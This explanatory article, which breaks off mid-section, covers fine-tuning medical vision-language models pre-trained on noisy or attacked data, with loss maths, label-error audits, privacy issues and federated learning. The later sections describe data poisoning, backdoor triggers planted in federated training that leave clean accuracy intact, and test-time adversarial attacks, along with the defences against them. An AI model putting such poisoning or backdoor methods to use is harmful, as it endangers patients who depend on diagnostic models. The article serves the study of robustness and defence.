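# Fine-tuning medical vision-language models that were pre-trained on noisy or attacked data

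## How medical vision-language models are trained and where noise enters

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together, so that it can match one to the other, describe an image or answer questions about it. Medical models learn from chest X-rays and radiologists' reports, tissue slides and pathologists' descriptions, or the figures and captions of journal articles. A hospital that wants such a model usually starts with one that has already gone through pre-training, the first and largest training run, which uses anywhere from a few hundred thousand to tens of millions of image-text pairs. The hospital then adapts the model to one task, such as finding a collapsed lung on an X-ray, by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples.

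People who fine-tune a medical vision-language model usually cannot inspect the image-text pairs it was pre-trained on, and some of those pairs are wrong. A caption may describe a different image, a report may leave out a finding, or someone may have altered the image or text on purpose. All such errors, accidental or deliberate, are called upstream noise, and the noise ratio γ is the percentage of pre-training pairs that are wrong or altered. How much harm a given γ does, and how much of it fine-tuning can repair, depends partly on how the training procedure handles wrong pairs.

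### A matching model: BiomedCLIP

A contrastive model has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called features. Training moves the features of a matching image and text together and those of a non-matching pair apart. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, made this approach famous with CLIP, a model for ordinary web pictures. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), CLIP uses a loss taken from a 2020 method developed on medical images and their reports.

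*BiomedCLIP* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought the method back to biomedicine on a far larger scale. It used 15,282,336 captioned figures from PubMed Central, a public archive of research papers. It replaced CLIP's text encoder with one trained on biomedical papers and lengthened the text window from 77 to 256 tokens (word pieces), enough for 90% of the captions. In a search of about 726,000 held-out pairs, the model ranked the right match first more than 56% of the time.

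The images and captions were collected automatically. The clean-up step removed articles with no figure references or with broken files, but did not check whether captions matched their images. Half of the images are composite figures, where one caption covers several panels. For a side experiment on chest X-rays, Zhang and colleagues used the finished model to score how well 100,000 figures matched their captions, then discarded the worst 90%. They wanted a small, consistent subset, so the 90% is not an estimate of γ, but discarding so many shows that they expected the match to vary considerably.

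The model still beat BioViL, a model built specially for radiology, on a standard pneumonia benchmark while using only 10% of the labels that BioViL had. Zhang and colleagues think their radiology pairs were probably much noisier than the hospital reports used to train BioViL. But the two models also differ in their encoders and in the amount and variety of their data, so the comparison doesn't show that noise hardly matters at this scale.

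### What one wrong pair does to the loss

Take a batch of N pairs, and let s<sub>ij</sub> be the cosine similarity between the features of image i and text j (1 when the two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated). The image-to-text loss for pair i is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to caption i when matching image i to one of the N captions. The loss is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as it falls towards 0. The learned temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability. CLIP also computes this loss from text to image and averages all 2N terms.

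Suppose a batch holds two pairs, each image has similarity 0.8 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other, and the temperature τ is 0.1. The loss is log(1 + e<sup>−6</sup>), about 0.0025. If the captions are swapped in the data file without changing the model, each image has similarity 0.2 with its listed caption and 0.8 with the other, and the loss is log(1 + e<sup>6</sup>), about 6.0.

The slope of this loss determines how strongly each pair pulls on the model. If p is the probability of the listed caption, the slope with respect to that pair's similarity has size (1 − p)/τ, which is 0.025 for the correct pair and 9.98 for the swapped one. The swapped pair therefore pulls about 400 times as hard. Because the formula treats every listed caption as correct, this pull moves the image towards a text that does not describe it and away from the text that does.

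The factor of 400 applies only to a batch of two, whereas BiomedCLIP's batches hold about 4,000 pairs. With 3,999 other captions at similarity 0.2 and the same temperature, even a correct pair has a loss of about 2.4, and a mismatched one pulls only a tenth harder. Halving the temperature to 0.05 raises the factor to roughly 40. So a wrong pair has the most influence on a model that already fits the rest of its data well. Early in training, when all similarities are alike, wrong and right pairs pull equally hard, so whichever kind is more numerous has more influence. Random mismatches should also cancel to some extent, since they pull in many directions, but a recurring error, such as the same wrong word on the same kind of image, does not cancel in this way.

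Contrastive training can introduce noise even when the data is flawless. The loss pushes each image away from every other caption in the batch, but two healthy chest X-rays may have interchangeable reports, so it can push an image away from a report that fits it. According to Zhang and colleagues, MedCLIP uses medical knowledge to reduce these false negatives.

### A text-writing model: MedGemma

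Contrastive models cannot generate text (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*). Generative models pass the image features to a language model, which produces a report or an answer token by token. Training on image-text pairs raises the probability of the words in the reference text given the image, so a model trained on a report that omits a fracture learns to omit it too.

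Google's MedGemma is a current open example, with versions of 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google first adapted an existing image encoder into MedSigLIP using over 33 million medical image-text pairs, 32.6 million of which used small patches of tissue slides. Medical data made up only 2% of the training mixture by weight, and the rest was the encoder's original, general training data, so upstream noise in a medical model can come from the web as well as from a clinic. Google then trained the language part on medical and general data, and finished with distillation (learning from a larger model's outputs) and reinforcement learning (training on a score for each answer).

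The MedGemma team cleaned some of the data by leaving out two question-answering datasets with possible quality problems and using only single-panel figures from PubMed Central. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) state in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the journal account of MedGemma, that licensing prevents them from sharing their internal datasets of tissue, skin, CT and MRI images. A hospital can therefore download the model's weights but can't check a large part of the medical data used in pre-training.

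Fine-tuning helped MedGemma 4B by very different amounts. In the technical report's experiments:

| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying colorectal tissue patches | Weighted F1 | 32.8 | 94.5 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung on X-ray | Accuracy | 85.9 | 87.8 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung on X-ray | F1 | 59.7 | 71.5 |
| Writing chest X-ray reports | RadGraph F1 | 29.5 | 30.3 |

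F1 combines missed cases and false alarms in one score, and RadGraph F1 compares the findings in a generated report with those in the radiologist's. The two lung rows come from one experiment, and they are a warning about measures: accuracy moved by 2 points and F1 by 12. The report-writing gain is small, perhaps because the model had already trained on that dataset. (The technical report attributes the 30.3 to supervised fine-tuning, while Sellergren and colleagues give the same score for reinforcement learning.)

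Later versions of a model can reuse an earlier encoder without retraining it. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google froze the MedSigLIP encoder and continued training only the language model, using new scans and records. Any errors the encoder had learned from its own image-text pairs therefore carried over unchanged to MedGemma 1.5.

### What each kind of fine-tuning can reach

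Linear probing does not change the pre-trained model. The hospital runs its images through the encoder, stores the features z, and trains only a linear classifier, softmax(Wz + b), on them. With 768 features and two diagnoses, the classifier has 1,538 parameters to learn, compared with 86 million in BiomedCLIP's image encoder. On MedSigLIP, a linear probe for grading diabetic eye disease reached an AUC of 0.857, up from 0.759 with no labelled examples (AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Across eight tissue tasks, the average AUC rose only slightly, from 0.870 to 0.878.

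MLP tuning replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network, a multi-layer perceptron. This network can recombine features and draw curved boundaries between diagnoses, but the features stay fixed. Both methods count as black-box tuning because they need the model's features, which a vendor could supply through an online service, but not its weights or training data. If pre-training has given two conditions the same features, no classifier that uses those features can tell them apart.

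Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires access to the model's weights. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to give W + BA. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, about 2%. Sellergren and colleagues used LoRA to compare MedGemma 4B with Gemma 3 4B, the general model it is based on, on three datasets new to MedGemma. MedGemma generally did better, most clearly with only a tenth of the training data. On the collapsed-lung task, Gemma 3 learned to give the more common answer every time, and Sellergren and colleagues suspect that MedGemma's radiology pre-training prevented this. Since the benefits of pre-training remained after LoRA fine-tuning, the harm from noisy or attacked pre-training data plausibly would too.

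Full fine-tuning, which Google used for the results in the table above, updates every weight. It requires access to the weights and more computing power than the other three methods. It also has the most freedom to overwrite what the model learned, whether from noise or from sound data. Lin, Xu and Qin (2025) warn in *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* that it may harm generalisation, and they cite evidence that LoRA and similar methods keep strong performance with much less computation. None of the four methods requires the pre-training data, so a hospital can use any of them without knowing anything about γ.

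Test results depend on the source of the test images as well as on the method. A test is in-domain when its data share a source with the fine-tuning data, and out-of-domain when they do not, as with images from a second hospital with different scanners. Mehmood and colleagues list a change of source among the main obstacles to clinical use, since a model trained on one institution's imaging protocol may do worse at another. Google's papers instead call a dataset out-of-distribution if none of it was used to develop MedGemma. They apply that label to the colorectal and collapsed-lung datasets, but Google fine-tuned on the training part of each and tested on the held-out part. Those results are therefore in-domain with respect to the fine-tuning data, and a score of 94.5 on the tissue patches does not predict the score on another laboratory's slides.

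### Five problems under one word

Researchers use "noise" to mean at least five kinds of fault, which differ in who causes them and when. A test that detects one can miss another.

| Problem | Who causes it | When it enters | How it would show in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched or mislabelled pre-training pairs | Usually nobody on purpose: automatic collection, labelling software, incomplete reports | Before or during pre-training | Changed accuracy on unaltered images, in-domain or out-of-domain, against a twin model with cleaner pre-training |
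| Adversarially altered pre-training pairs | Someone who computes small, misleading changes to images or texts, or a researcher imitating that | Before pre-training | Changed accuracy on unaltered images, against a twin that learned from the unaltered pairs |
| Backdoor | An attacker who picks a trigger and the behaviour it should set off | During pre-training or fine-tuning | Normal results on ordinary images, the planted behaviour on images with the trigger |
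| Wrong labels in the fine-tuning data | Annotators or labelling software working for the adapting hospital | During fine-tuning | Lower accuracy against expert-checked labels; a test set with the same errors can hide it |
| Attacked or degraded inputs at use | An attacker who alters the input, or a poor scanner, patient movement or file compression | After training, with each input | Good accuracy on unaltered images, lower accuracy on altered or degraded copies |

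The faults in the first two rows are hard for a hospital to diagnose because doing so requires a twin model, which it doesn't have. A low score could equally come from a small fine-tuning set or a difficult task. Backdoors are even harder to diagnose because an ordinary test set contains no trigger, so the score may not be low. Wrong fine-tuning labels are the only fault in data that the hospital controls, and it can check for them by having a specialist re-read a sample.

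Three of the rows involve attacks, and most of the confusion arises among them. In a test-time attack, the attacker computes a change to an image that the finished model is about to read. Researchers measure the effect by comparing clean accuracy, on unaltered inputs, with robust accuracy, on attacked ones. A model pre-trained on clean data can still have very low robust accuracy. Adversarial upstream noise uses similar computed changes but places them in the pre-training pairs, so the damage can appear on ordinary scans years later. Unlike a backdoor, it does not involve a trigger.

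Published summaries sometimes blur the difference between adversarial noise in pre-training data and attacks on a deployed model. Lin and colleagues discuss a 2024 method called Rectify Adversarial Noise (RAN) under the heading of robustness, moving within a few sentences from adversarial noise to inconsistent clinical records, and then to the finding that moderate adversarial noise can make a model more robust. A reader could easily take that finding as advice about attacks on a deployed model, but RAN concerns altered pre-training pairs. Separate tests are needed to show whether a defence against those also protects against scans attacked at the time of use.

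## Privacy rules and the noise in medical training data

Researchers often blame patient privacy for noise in medical pre-training data. Han, Jin and colleagues (2024), who proposed RAN in *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, argue that confidentiality limits access to medical datasets, which may therefore contain imperceptible noise. They give this as a reason for their work but do not measure how confidentiality affects noise.

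Privacy rules could contribute to noise in several ways. Removing identifying words can damage a report. Outsiders can't check a closed dataset. A shortage of shareable records pushes developers towards journal figures, labels extracted by software, and synthetic text and images. In federated training, where hospitals train one model together without pooling their records, staff at one hospital can't see the errors in another's records. The evidence for these effects is very uneven. Measured error rates for extracted labels are high, but privacy is not the main reason developers use them. Removing identifying words probably does little damage, although the developers of one large X-ray collection tested only for identifiers left behind, not for useful words lost. Closed datasets and federated training mostly hide errors that were already there.

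### What de-identification removes

Before sharing reports, a hospital has to remove names, dates and other identifiers. Some public chest X-ray reports have "XXXX" in place of removed words. MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports, uses three underscores. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*, tested their removal software by marking every identifier in 2,238 reports by hand. Of 324,641 words, 9,778 were identifiers (3%, or about four per report), and the software missed eight of them.

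This test counted the identifiers that the software missed, but Johnson and colleagues do not report how many harmless words it deleted. Three of the eight missed identifiers were clinicians' names that are also English words, such as Rose, and a rule strict enough to catch those would delete the ordinary words too. For images, software blacked out any lettering that looked like an identifier and was designed to err towards removal. Reviewers then checked 6,900 images and found no identifiers, but did not count how often a black box covered something useful.

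Most correct removals probably do a model little harm. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reprints a MIMIC-CXR report in which a blank replaces the date of an earlier X-ray and all the findings are intact. Unlike a swapped caption, a blank doesn't misdescribe the image. Blanks also occur in so many reports that they give a contrastive model little help in telling one report from another, so the model is unlikely to link them to anything in the image. A model that generates text might learn to write blanks into its own reports, which would be a nuisance but easy to spot.

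### Datasets that outsiders cannot check

A closed dataset may be cleaner than a public one, but outsiders cannot check. *CLIPin* (2025) describes a collection of retinal photographs and diagnostic reports from 172 hospitals in mainland China. Its developers started with over 900,000 images, filtered them by image type and report content, removed redundant ones and kept about 452,000. Privacy regulations and institutional policies prevent them from releasing the collection, even de-identified. Outsiders therefore cannot sample it and count the wrong image-report pairs, so its error rate is unknown, though not necessarily high. Error rates are also unknown for MedGemma's internal scans and for the private hospital and company data that, according to *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, many chest X-ray studies still use.

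A medical dataset can protect patients' privacy and still be available to researchers. Researchers can use MIMIC-CXR after completing a course on human-subjects research and signing a data use agreement. This access allowed two radiologists working with Rafferty and Rajan to review labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford, and they found substantial disagreement. Datasets can also be closed for reasons other than privacy. BiomedCLIP's 15 million figures came from published articles, but the collection was still not public when *Advancing Medical Representation Learning Through High-Quality Data* (Baghbanzadeh, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) compared medical datasets.

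### Labels mined from reports

Large X-ray collections need labels for training and testing, but radiologists don't have time to write them all. VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, has 18,000 images, and three radiologists independently labelled each training image (*Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*). ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has 112,120 images. Its developers labelled them with software that searched the radiology reports for disease names and tried to recognise negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia".

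Oakden-Rayner (2019), a radiologist, checked the result in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*. He looked at 50 images for each label and recorded the share that showed the labelled finding, called the positive predictive value. He judged the images by a permissive rule, which accepted any plausible sign of the finding, and by a stricter one closer to clinical practice. The last column of the table below gives the developers' own estimate, from testing the software on reports from another dataset.

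| Label | Correct, permissive rule | Correct, clinical rule | Developers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Fibrosis | 46% | 26% | not given |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not given |
| No finding | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The emphysema label was the least accurate because the word has two meanings. In 86% of the images with that label, it referred to air trapped under the skin rather than the lung disease. The label for a collapsed lung appeared much more reliable, with 90% of labels correct, but 80% of the correctly labelled images showed a chest drain, which treats the condition. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct. A model could therefore score well on this label by learning to recognise drains.

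Oakden-Rayner concludes that even perfect extraction from reports would give poor labels, because radiologists leave out findings that are already known or don't matter to the referring doctor. Such omissions explain wrong "no finding" labels but not an enlarged heart that the report mentions and the image does not show. Part of that mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between readers. He was the only reader, and with 50 images a result of 60% could be off by about 14 percentage points either way.

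Other readers also found many errors. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, three physicians rated the NIH labels 65% to 84% accurate and CheXpert's 61% to 77%. A radiologist who reviewed both sets twice rated the NIH labels 67.5% and 65% accurate, and CheXpert's 81% and 77%. The two readings agreed on 92% of the NIH images but only 56% of the CheXpert ones. If agreement meant giving the same verdict on a label, 56% would be impossible with those accuracy scores, so the researchers may have counted it differently. *Efficient Thorax Disease Classification and Localization Using DCNN and Chest X-ray Images* still repeats the expectation that the labels in ChestX-ray14, the NIH dataset, are more than 90% accurate.

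These error rates can't be used as values of γ. A contrastive model usually learns from the report itself, so the labelling software's misreading of a negation may never reach it. Rafferty and Rajan show a lymphoma patient's report that finds no sign of pneumonia but that the software labelled as pneumonia. A model trained on the image and report would get the correct sentence. The mistake becomes upstream noise only if developers use the labels in pre-training; otherwise it affects fine-tuning and test scores. Privacy also explains little of this labelling error, since the developers had the reports but lacked radiologists' time to label them.

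### Journal figures and synthetic text

Journal articles contain far more captioned medical images than hospitals release. *BIOMEDICA* (2025) collected over 24 million pairs from 6 million articles. *Open-PMC-18M* (Baghbanzadeh, Ashkezari and colleagues, 2025) kept only the clinical images, microscopy, immunoassays and chemical structures, which left 6 million. Many of the others were charts, plots and tables. A chart with the right caption is still a correct pair, even though it is irrelevant to a radiology model, so the discarded three quarters are not an estimate of γ either.

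Composite figures are a more direct source of mismatch. To separate the panels, *Open-PMC-18M* trained a detector on 500,000 artificial composites. Its F1 score was 99.96% on new artificial figures but 73.55% on a benchmark of real ones. Splitting the 6 million figures produced about 32 million panels, which filtering reduced to 18 million. Each panel kept the caption of the whole figure, so a CT scan can still be paired with text about a tissue slide from the same figure.

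In Open-PMC, an earlier dataset from the same group, the language model GPT-4o also divided the captions, but panels without a readable label kept the full text. Three reviewers checked 1,000 of its images and agreed with 87% of the image types (radiology, microscopy or photograph) that a smaller model had assigned. None of these figures measures how often a caption describes the wrong image. ROCOv2, a set of radiology images from journal articles that Han and colleagues used for their experiment on attacked pairs, may also contain errors. Their 0% noise ratio means only that they added no noise.

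Han and colleagues also warn about the growing use of synthetic reports and images, citing other work that claims these make models easier to attack. Open-PMC's developers ran a mild test of machine-written text. They had GPT-4o-mini summarise what each article said about a figure, added the summary to the caption, and measured recall, here the share of searches that put the right match among the first 200 results. Average recall rose only from 16.0% to 16.2%. It improved for X-rays and medical photographs but fell for microscopy, from 16.6% to 14.7% when searching for images by text and from 16.2% to 13.9% when searching for text by image. The experiment doesn't show whether errors in the summaries caused the fall, and it provides little evidence about fully synthetic data.

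### How federated training works

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model while their records stay where they are:

1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own data for a few passes.
3. The hospitals send back their updated weights, not their images or reports.
4. The server averages the weights and starts the next round with the result.

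In the standard method, FedAvg, larger datasets count for more:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Here θ<sub>k</sub> stands for the weights from hospital k, n<sub>k</sub> for its number of training examples, and n for the total number of examples across all K hospitals. If five hospitals have the same number of examples, each hospital's weights count for a fifth of the average in every round.

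This procedure adds no errors to the records, but the server can't inspect suspicious pairs, and a hospital with bad labels, or an attacker inside one, keeps contributing round after round. Hospitals also label differently, so an unusual set of weights may reflect only a different labelling convention.

### Attacks on a federated model

In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) attacked a small system of this kind. Five simulated hospitals, each with mostly one class of image, trained the general-purpose model CLIP for 50 rounds. In most experiments, its image encoder stayed frozen. The tasks were to recognise nine types of bowel tissue (PathMNIST), eleven organs on CT (OrganAMNIST) and eight types of kidney cell (TissueMNIST). The study therefore deals with federated fine-tuning and doesn't measure noise in medical pre-training.

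Fime and colleagues also tried three variants of FedAvg. FedProx penalises a hospital's model for drifting from the shared one. FedPer gives each hospital its own classifier, and FedBN lets each keep its own normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network. The table shows accuracy on OrganAMNIST, first on clean images and then under a weak attack that human readers would be unlikely to notice. This attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in ten small steps, each in a direction that increases the model's error.

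| Method | Clean, frozen encoder | Attacked, frozen encoder | Attacked, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.1% | 77.0% | 5.2% |
| FedProx | 76.1% | 5.6% | 89.4% |
| FedPer | 40.8% | 0.8% | 91.7% |
| FedBN | 72.9% | 2.8% | 96.4% |

With a frozen encoder, FedAvg held up far better than the others. It was also fragile on the other two tasks, where the same attack cut its accuracy from 84.7% to 37.8% on bowel tissue and from 59.0% to 3.7% on kidney cells. Fime and colleagues describe the damage as spreading from one hospital through the averaging, but these scores appear to come from testing a finished model on attacked images. If so, the attacks happened at test time and the averaging did not spread the damage.

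The ranking reverses in the last column. FedAvg scored 5.2%, but the attack succeeded on only about 9% of images, so the model must have been failing before the attack. The other three methods kept about 90% accuracy or more when the hospitals trained every weight, which suggests that the frozen general encoder was the weak point. However, the comparison covers only one dataset, and full training took 4.2 times as long.

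A separate experiment did poison the training data, by planting a backdoor. With FedProx, accuracy on clean bowel-tissue images stayed at about 76%, yet the trigger worked on 51% to 56% of the images that carried it. On kidney cells it worked almost every time, again with little loss of clean accuracy. A hospital testing only ordinary images would have missed both backdoors. FedAvg's results are harder to interpret. The attack succeeded on 100% of kidney-cell images, but clean accuracy was exactly 32.07% at all three attack strengths. That would be expected if the model gave every image the same answer, in which case the trigger had no effect. Fime and colleagues don't describe the trigger or state how many images they poisoned, so it is hard to judge how realistic the attack was.

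They also tested two defences that correct the input or its features at the time of use. They report that both helped, but for FedAvg on OrganAMNIST, under the attack in the table, accuracy fell from 77.0% without a defence to 73.8% with CLIPure and 21.0% with Test-Time Counter-Attack.

### Smaller curated sets against larger uncurated ones

Developers who control pre-training can remove bad pairs before a model learns from them. Open-PMC tested one such step by training one model on 792,000 composite figures and another on 792,000 single panels. Both models then classified images without any labelled examples. The model trained on single panels had higher F1 scores on all five radiology tasks, by 10 points for pneumonia (73.6 against 63.6) and by between 1 and 6 points for the others.

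Their broader claim, that quality can beat quantity, has weaker support. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues report an average recall of 17.0% for the model trained on Open-PMC's 2.2 million pairs, against 16.8% for BiomedCLIP and 13.9% for a model trained on a filtered part of BIOMEDICA. However, the microscopy scores behind the 17.0% are identical to those of the Open-PMC version without machine-written summaries, while the other scores match the version with them. Averaged separately, the two versions score 16.0% and 16.2%, both slightly below BiomedCLIP. Coming that close with about a seventh of the data is still a good result for curation.

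In the later *Open-PMC-18M* experiments, a model trained on the 6 million relevant figures, without splitting them into panels, reached an average recall of 21.2%. Splitting them into 18 million panels raised this only to 21.6%. Both results are far above BiomedCLIP's, which suggests that most of the improvement came from removing irrelevant images. But Baghbanzadeh and colleagues downloaded BiomedCLIP already trained and trained their own models differently, so data quality may not account for the whole gap. The model trained on the 6 million unsplit figures also did better than the one trained on 2.2 million carefully divided ones in the earlier study, so cutting a dataset too far probably hurts performance.

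Results from 2026 also favour larger datasets when quality stays the same. *MedP-CLIP* (2026) trained on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of one dataset, from 0.6 million to 6.4 million images, and accuracy on a brain-scan task increased with the amount of data. This is compatible with the Open-PMC results. Discarding an image-text pair helps if the pair misleads the model or teaches it nothing relevant, and hurts if the pair was sound.

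### Making pre-training itself more robust

Two preprints from February 2026 change the training method instead of the dataset. In *Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models*, Filvantorkaman and Piri (2026) hide parts of each image and text and train the model to fill them in. Additional loss terms encourage similar features across hospitals and scanners, and prepare the model for cases where the image or the text is missing. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, accuracy with degraded inputs rose from 69.1% to 75.6%. Accuracy on test data from a different source reached 78.9%, 3.8 points above the best competing method. The method addresses differences between scanners, sites and reporting styles. It was not designed to detect captions paired with the wrong image, and these scores don't measure whether it would help with them.

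*LLM-Guided Diagnostic Evidence Alignment for Medical Vision–Language Pretraining under Limited Pairing* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses scarcity more directly. A language model extracts short descriptions of abnormal findings from the reports. The training procedure then uses a few known pairs, along with similarities among images and among reports, to match many unpaired images and reports. If image B closely resembles image A, for example, it becomes a partial match for image A's report. Yan and colleagues report results comparable to those of methods trained on many more true pairs, so the approach could reduce the need for journal figures. It also makes each known pair more important, because the procedure adds the original pairings back at every step, and a wrong one would stay in place and spread to similar images and reports.

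Only whoever runs the pre-training can take any of these measures. A large research hospital could do some pre-training itself, since training on *Open-PMC-18M* took eight data-centre graphics processors five days. But most hospitals adapt a finished model and have no say in its pre-training.

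## How wrong labels in pre-training change a model's features (2023–2025)

A hospital that adapts a pre-trained model can't remove the errors from the original training data, so it needs to know how those errors affected the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran what they describe as the first study of this problem, *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, using ordinary photographs rather than medical images. They found that a small share of wrong labels in pre-training slightly improved accuracy on in-domain tests, but any share lowered accuracy on out-of-domain tests.

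Earlier research on wrong labels, known as noisy label learning, dealt mostly with labels in the task data. It produced loss functions that tolerate wrong labels, ways to estimate how many labels are wrong, and ways to correct them. All of these methods need access to the labels. Chen and colleagues study a different problem, which they call noisy model learning. In this problem, the wrong labels are in pre-training data that the user never sees, the task labels may be correct, and the user may have access only to the model's features.

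CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, an uncurated set of about two billion image-text pairs, perform only as well as CLIP models trained on 400 million pairs that OpenAI had cleaned. But the two datasets differ in more than their error rates, so measuring the effect of noise alone requires a controlled experiment.

### The experiment

Chen and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image model, on two datasets, and for each dataset they varied only the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-1K contains photographs that each have one of 1,000 class labels, and they replaced some of these labels with a randomly chosen wrong class. YFCC15M contains 15 million captioned photographs. They trained on it with CLIP's contrastive method and swapped captions between randomly chosen photographs. For each dataset they used noise ratios (γ) of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, which gave ten models. At 0% they added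 no errors, but the original datasets already contain some.

They then froze each model and trained a linear probe on its features for 14 in-domain tasks, including pet breeds, car models, satellite images, house numbers and tissue patches. In-domain here means that the probe trains and tests on the same dataset, so the satellite task counts even though its images look nothing like most of ImageNet.

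The out-of-domain tests used DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art of the same 345 kinds of object. The probe was trained on either photographs or sketches and tested on the other three styles. For the YFCC15M models, a probe was also trained on ImageNet and tested on six variants of that dataset.

### What a little noise did

Average in-domain accuracy rose when the noise rate γ went from 0% to 5% or 10%, then fell as γ increased further. Out-of-domain accuracy was already lower at 5% and kept falling. Both effects appeared in a single DomainNet experiment, where a probe on an encoder pre-trained with 5% noise did better on new images from the domain it was trained on and worse on images from other domains.

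The noise made the features slightly more useful for other in-domain tasks but made the models worse at their original one. The ImageNet model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.96% to 79.18% at 5% noise and to 73.11% at 30%. The accuracy of the YFCC15M model, which classified the same images without any labelled examples, fell from 32.64% to 30.86% and 26.53% at the same noise levels.

The benefit of slight noise can be very small. When Chen and colleagues used MLP tuning instead of a linear probe, average in-domain accuracy was 73.96% for the clean ImageNet model, 73.97% for the one with 5% noise and 73.13% for the one with 10%. For YFCC15M, the figures were 66.11%, 66.19% and 65.93%. The clean and 5% models are practically tied in both cases, so this result is not a good reason to add errors to a dataset.

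The drop in out-of-domain performance matters more to a hospital, and in-domain tests can't reveal it. Suppose a hospital compares two encoders on its own held-out scans and picks the one that scores slightly higher. If that encoder was pre-trained on noisier data, it could perform worse than the other when the hospital buys a new scanner or shares the model with another site.

### Measuring the shape of the features

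Chen and colleagues looked at the overall shape of the features to find out what the noise had changed inside the models. If an encoder turns each of M images into D numbers, each image is a point in D-dimensional space, and the M images form a cloud of points. The cloud may be long and thin, or closer to a ball.

Singular value decomposition describes that shape. It finds the direction in which the points, taken together, extend furthest from zero, then the direction at right angles to it in which they extend furthest, and so on through all D dimensions. Each direction's singular value, σ, measures how far the points extend along it. In a cigar the first singular value is much larger than the rest, and in a ball they are all similar. The spectrum is the list of singular values from largest to smallest. If the features are the rows of a matrix F, the decomposition is F = UΣV<sup>⊤</sup>,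 with the singular values on the diagonal of Σ.

Chen and colleagues summarise the spectrum with two numbers. Singular value entropy (SVE) measures how evenly the cloud spreads over its directions:

$$\text{SVE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j}$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the total that belongs to direction i. The largest singular value ratio (LSVR) uses only the first share:

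$$\text{LSVR} = -\log \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j}$$

For example, if an encoder has four features with singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the values add up to 10, so their shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the four terms of the entropy are 0.31, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.23, which add up to about 1.09. The LSVR is −log 0.6, or about 0.51.

A flatter spectrum of 4, 2, 2 and 2 still totals 10, but the shares are now 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy rises to about 1.33, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equal values, and the LSVR rises to −log 0.4, about 0.92.

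The name of the second measure is misleading because the minus sign makes a higher LSVR mean a weaker leading direction. In their main text, Chen and colleagues describe the LSVR as rising with noise while the largest singular value shrinks, which agrees with the formula, but they mistakenly describe it as dropping in the caption of the matching chart.

In the experiments, noise flattened the spectrum, as in the change from (6, 2, 1, 1) to (4, 2, 2, 2). Entropy rose slightly at 5% or 10% noise and kept rising at higher noise levels. The LSVR also rose steadily, and models with a higher LSVR did worse out-of-domain.

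Their explanation is that a network can't fit a wrong label with a general rule, so it has to memorise the exception, which takes up extra directions in feature space. A few extra directions give a linear probe more features to use, which improves in-domain performance. With more noise, the extra directions hold mostly memorised errors. Meanwhile, the leading direction, which earlier research linked to how well features transfer to new kinds of data, weakens.

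### How NMTune reshapes the features

Chen and colleagues then designed a fine-tuning method, NMTune, to shift the spectrum in the opposite direction. It leaves the encoder unchanged and passes the encoder's features F through a two-layer MLP to produce new features Z. It then trains a classifier on Z using cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probability on the correct class, and three other losses. Because NMTune needs only the encoder's features, it is a form of black-box tuning.

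The consistency loss keeps the new features close to the old ones, so that the MLP does not throw away what the encoder learned:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \left\lVert \frac{F}{\lVert F\rVert_2} - \frac{Z}{\lVert Z\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2^2$$

Both sets of features are scaled to the same overall size first, so only differences in their pattern count.

The covariance loss discourages different features from carrying the same information:

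$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COV}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i\neq j}\left[C(Z)\right]_{ij}^2$$

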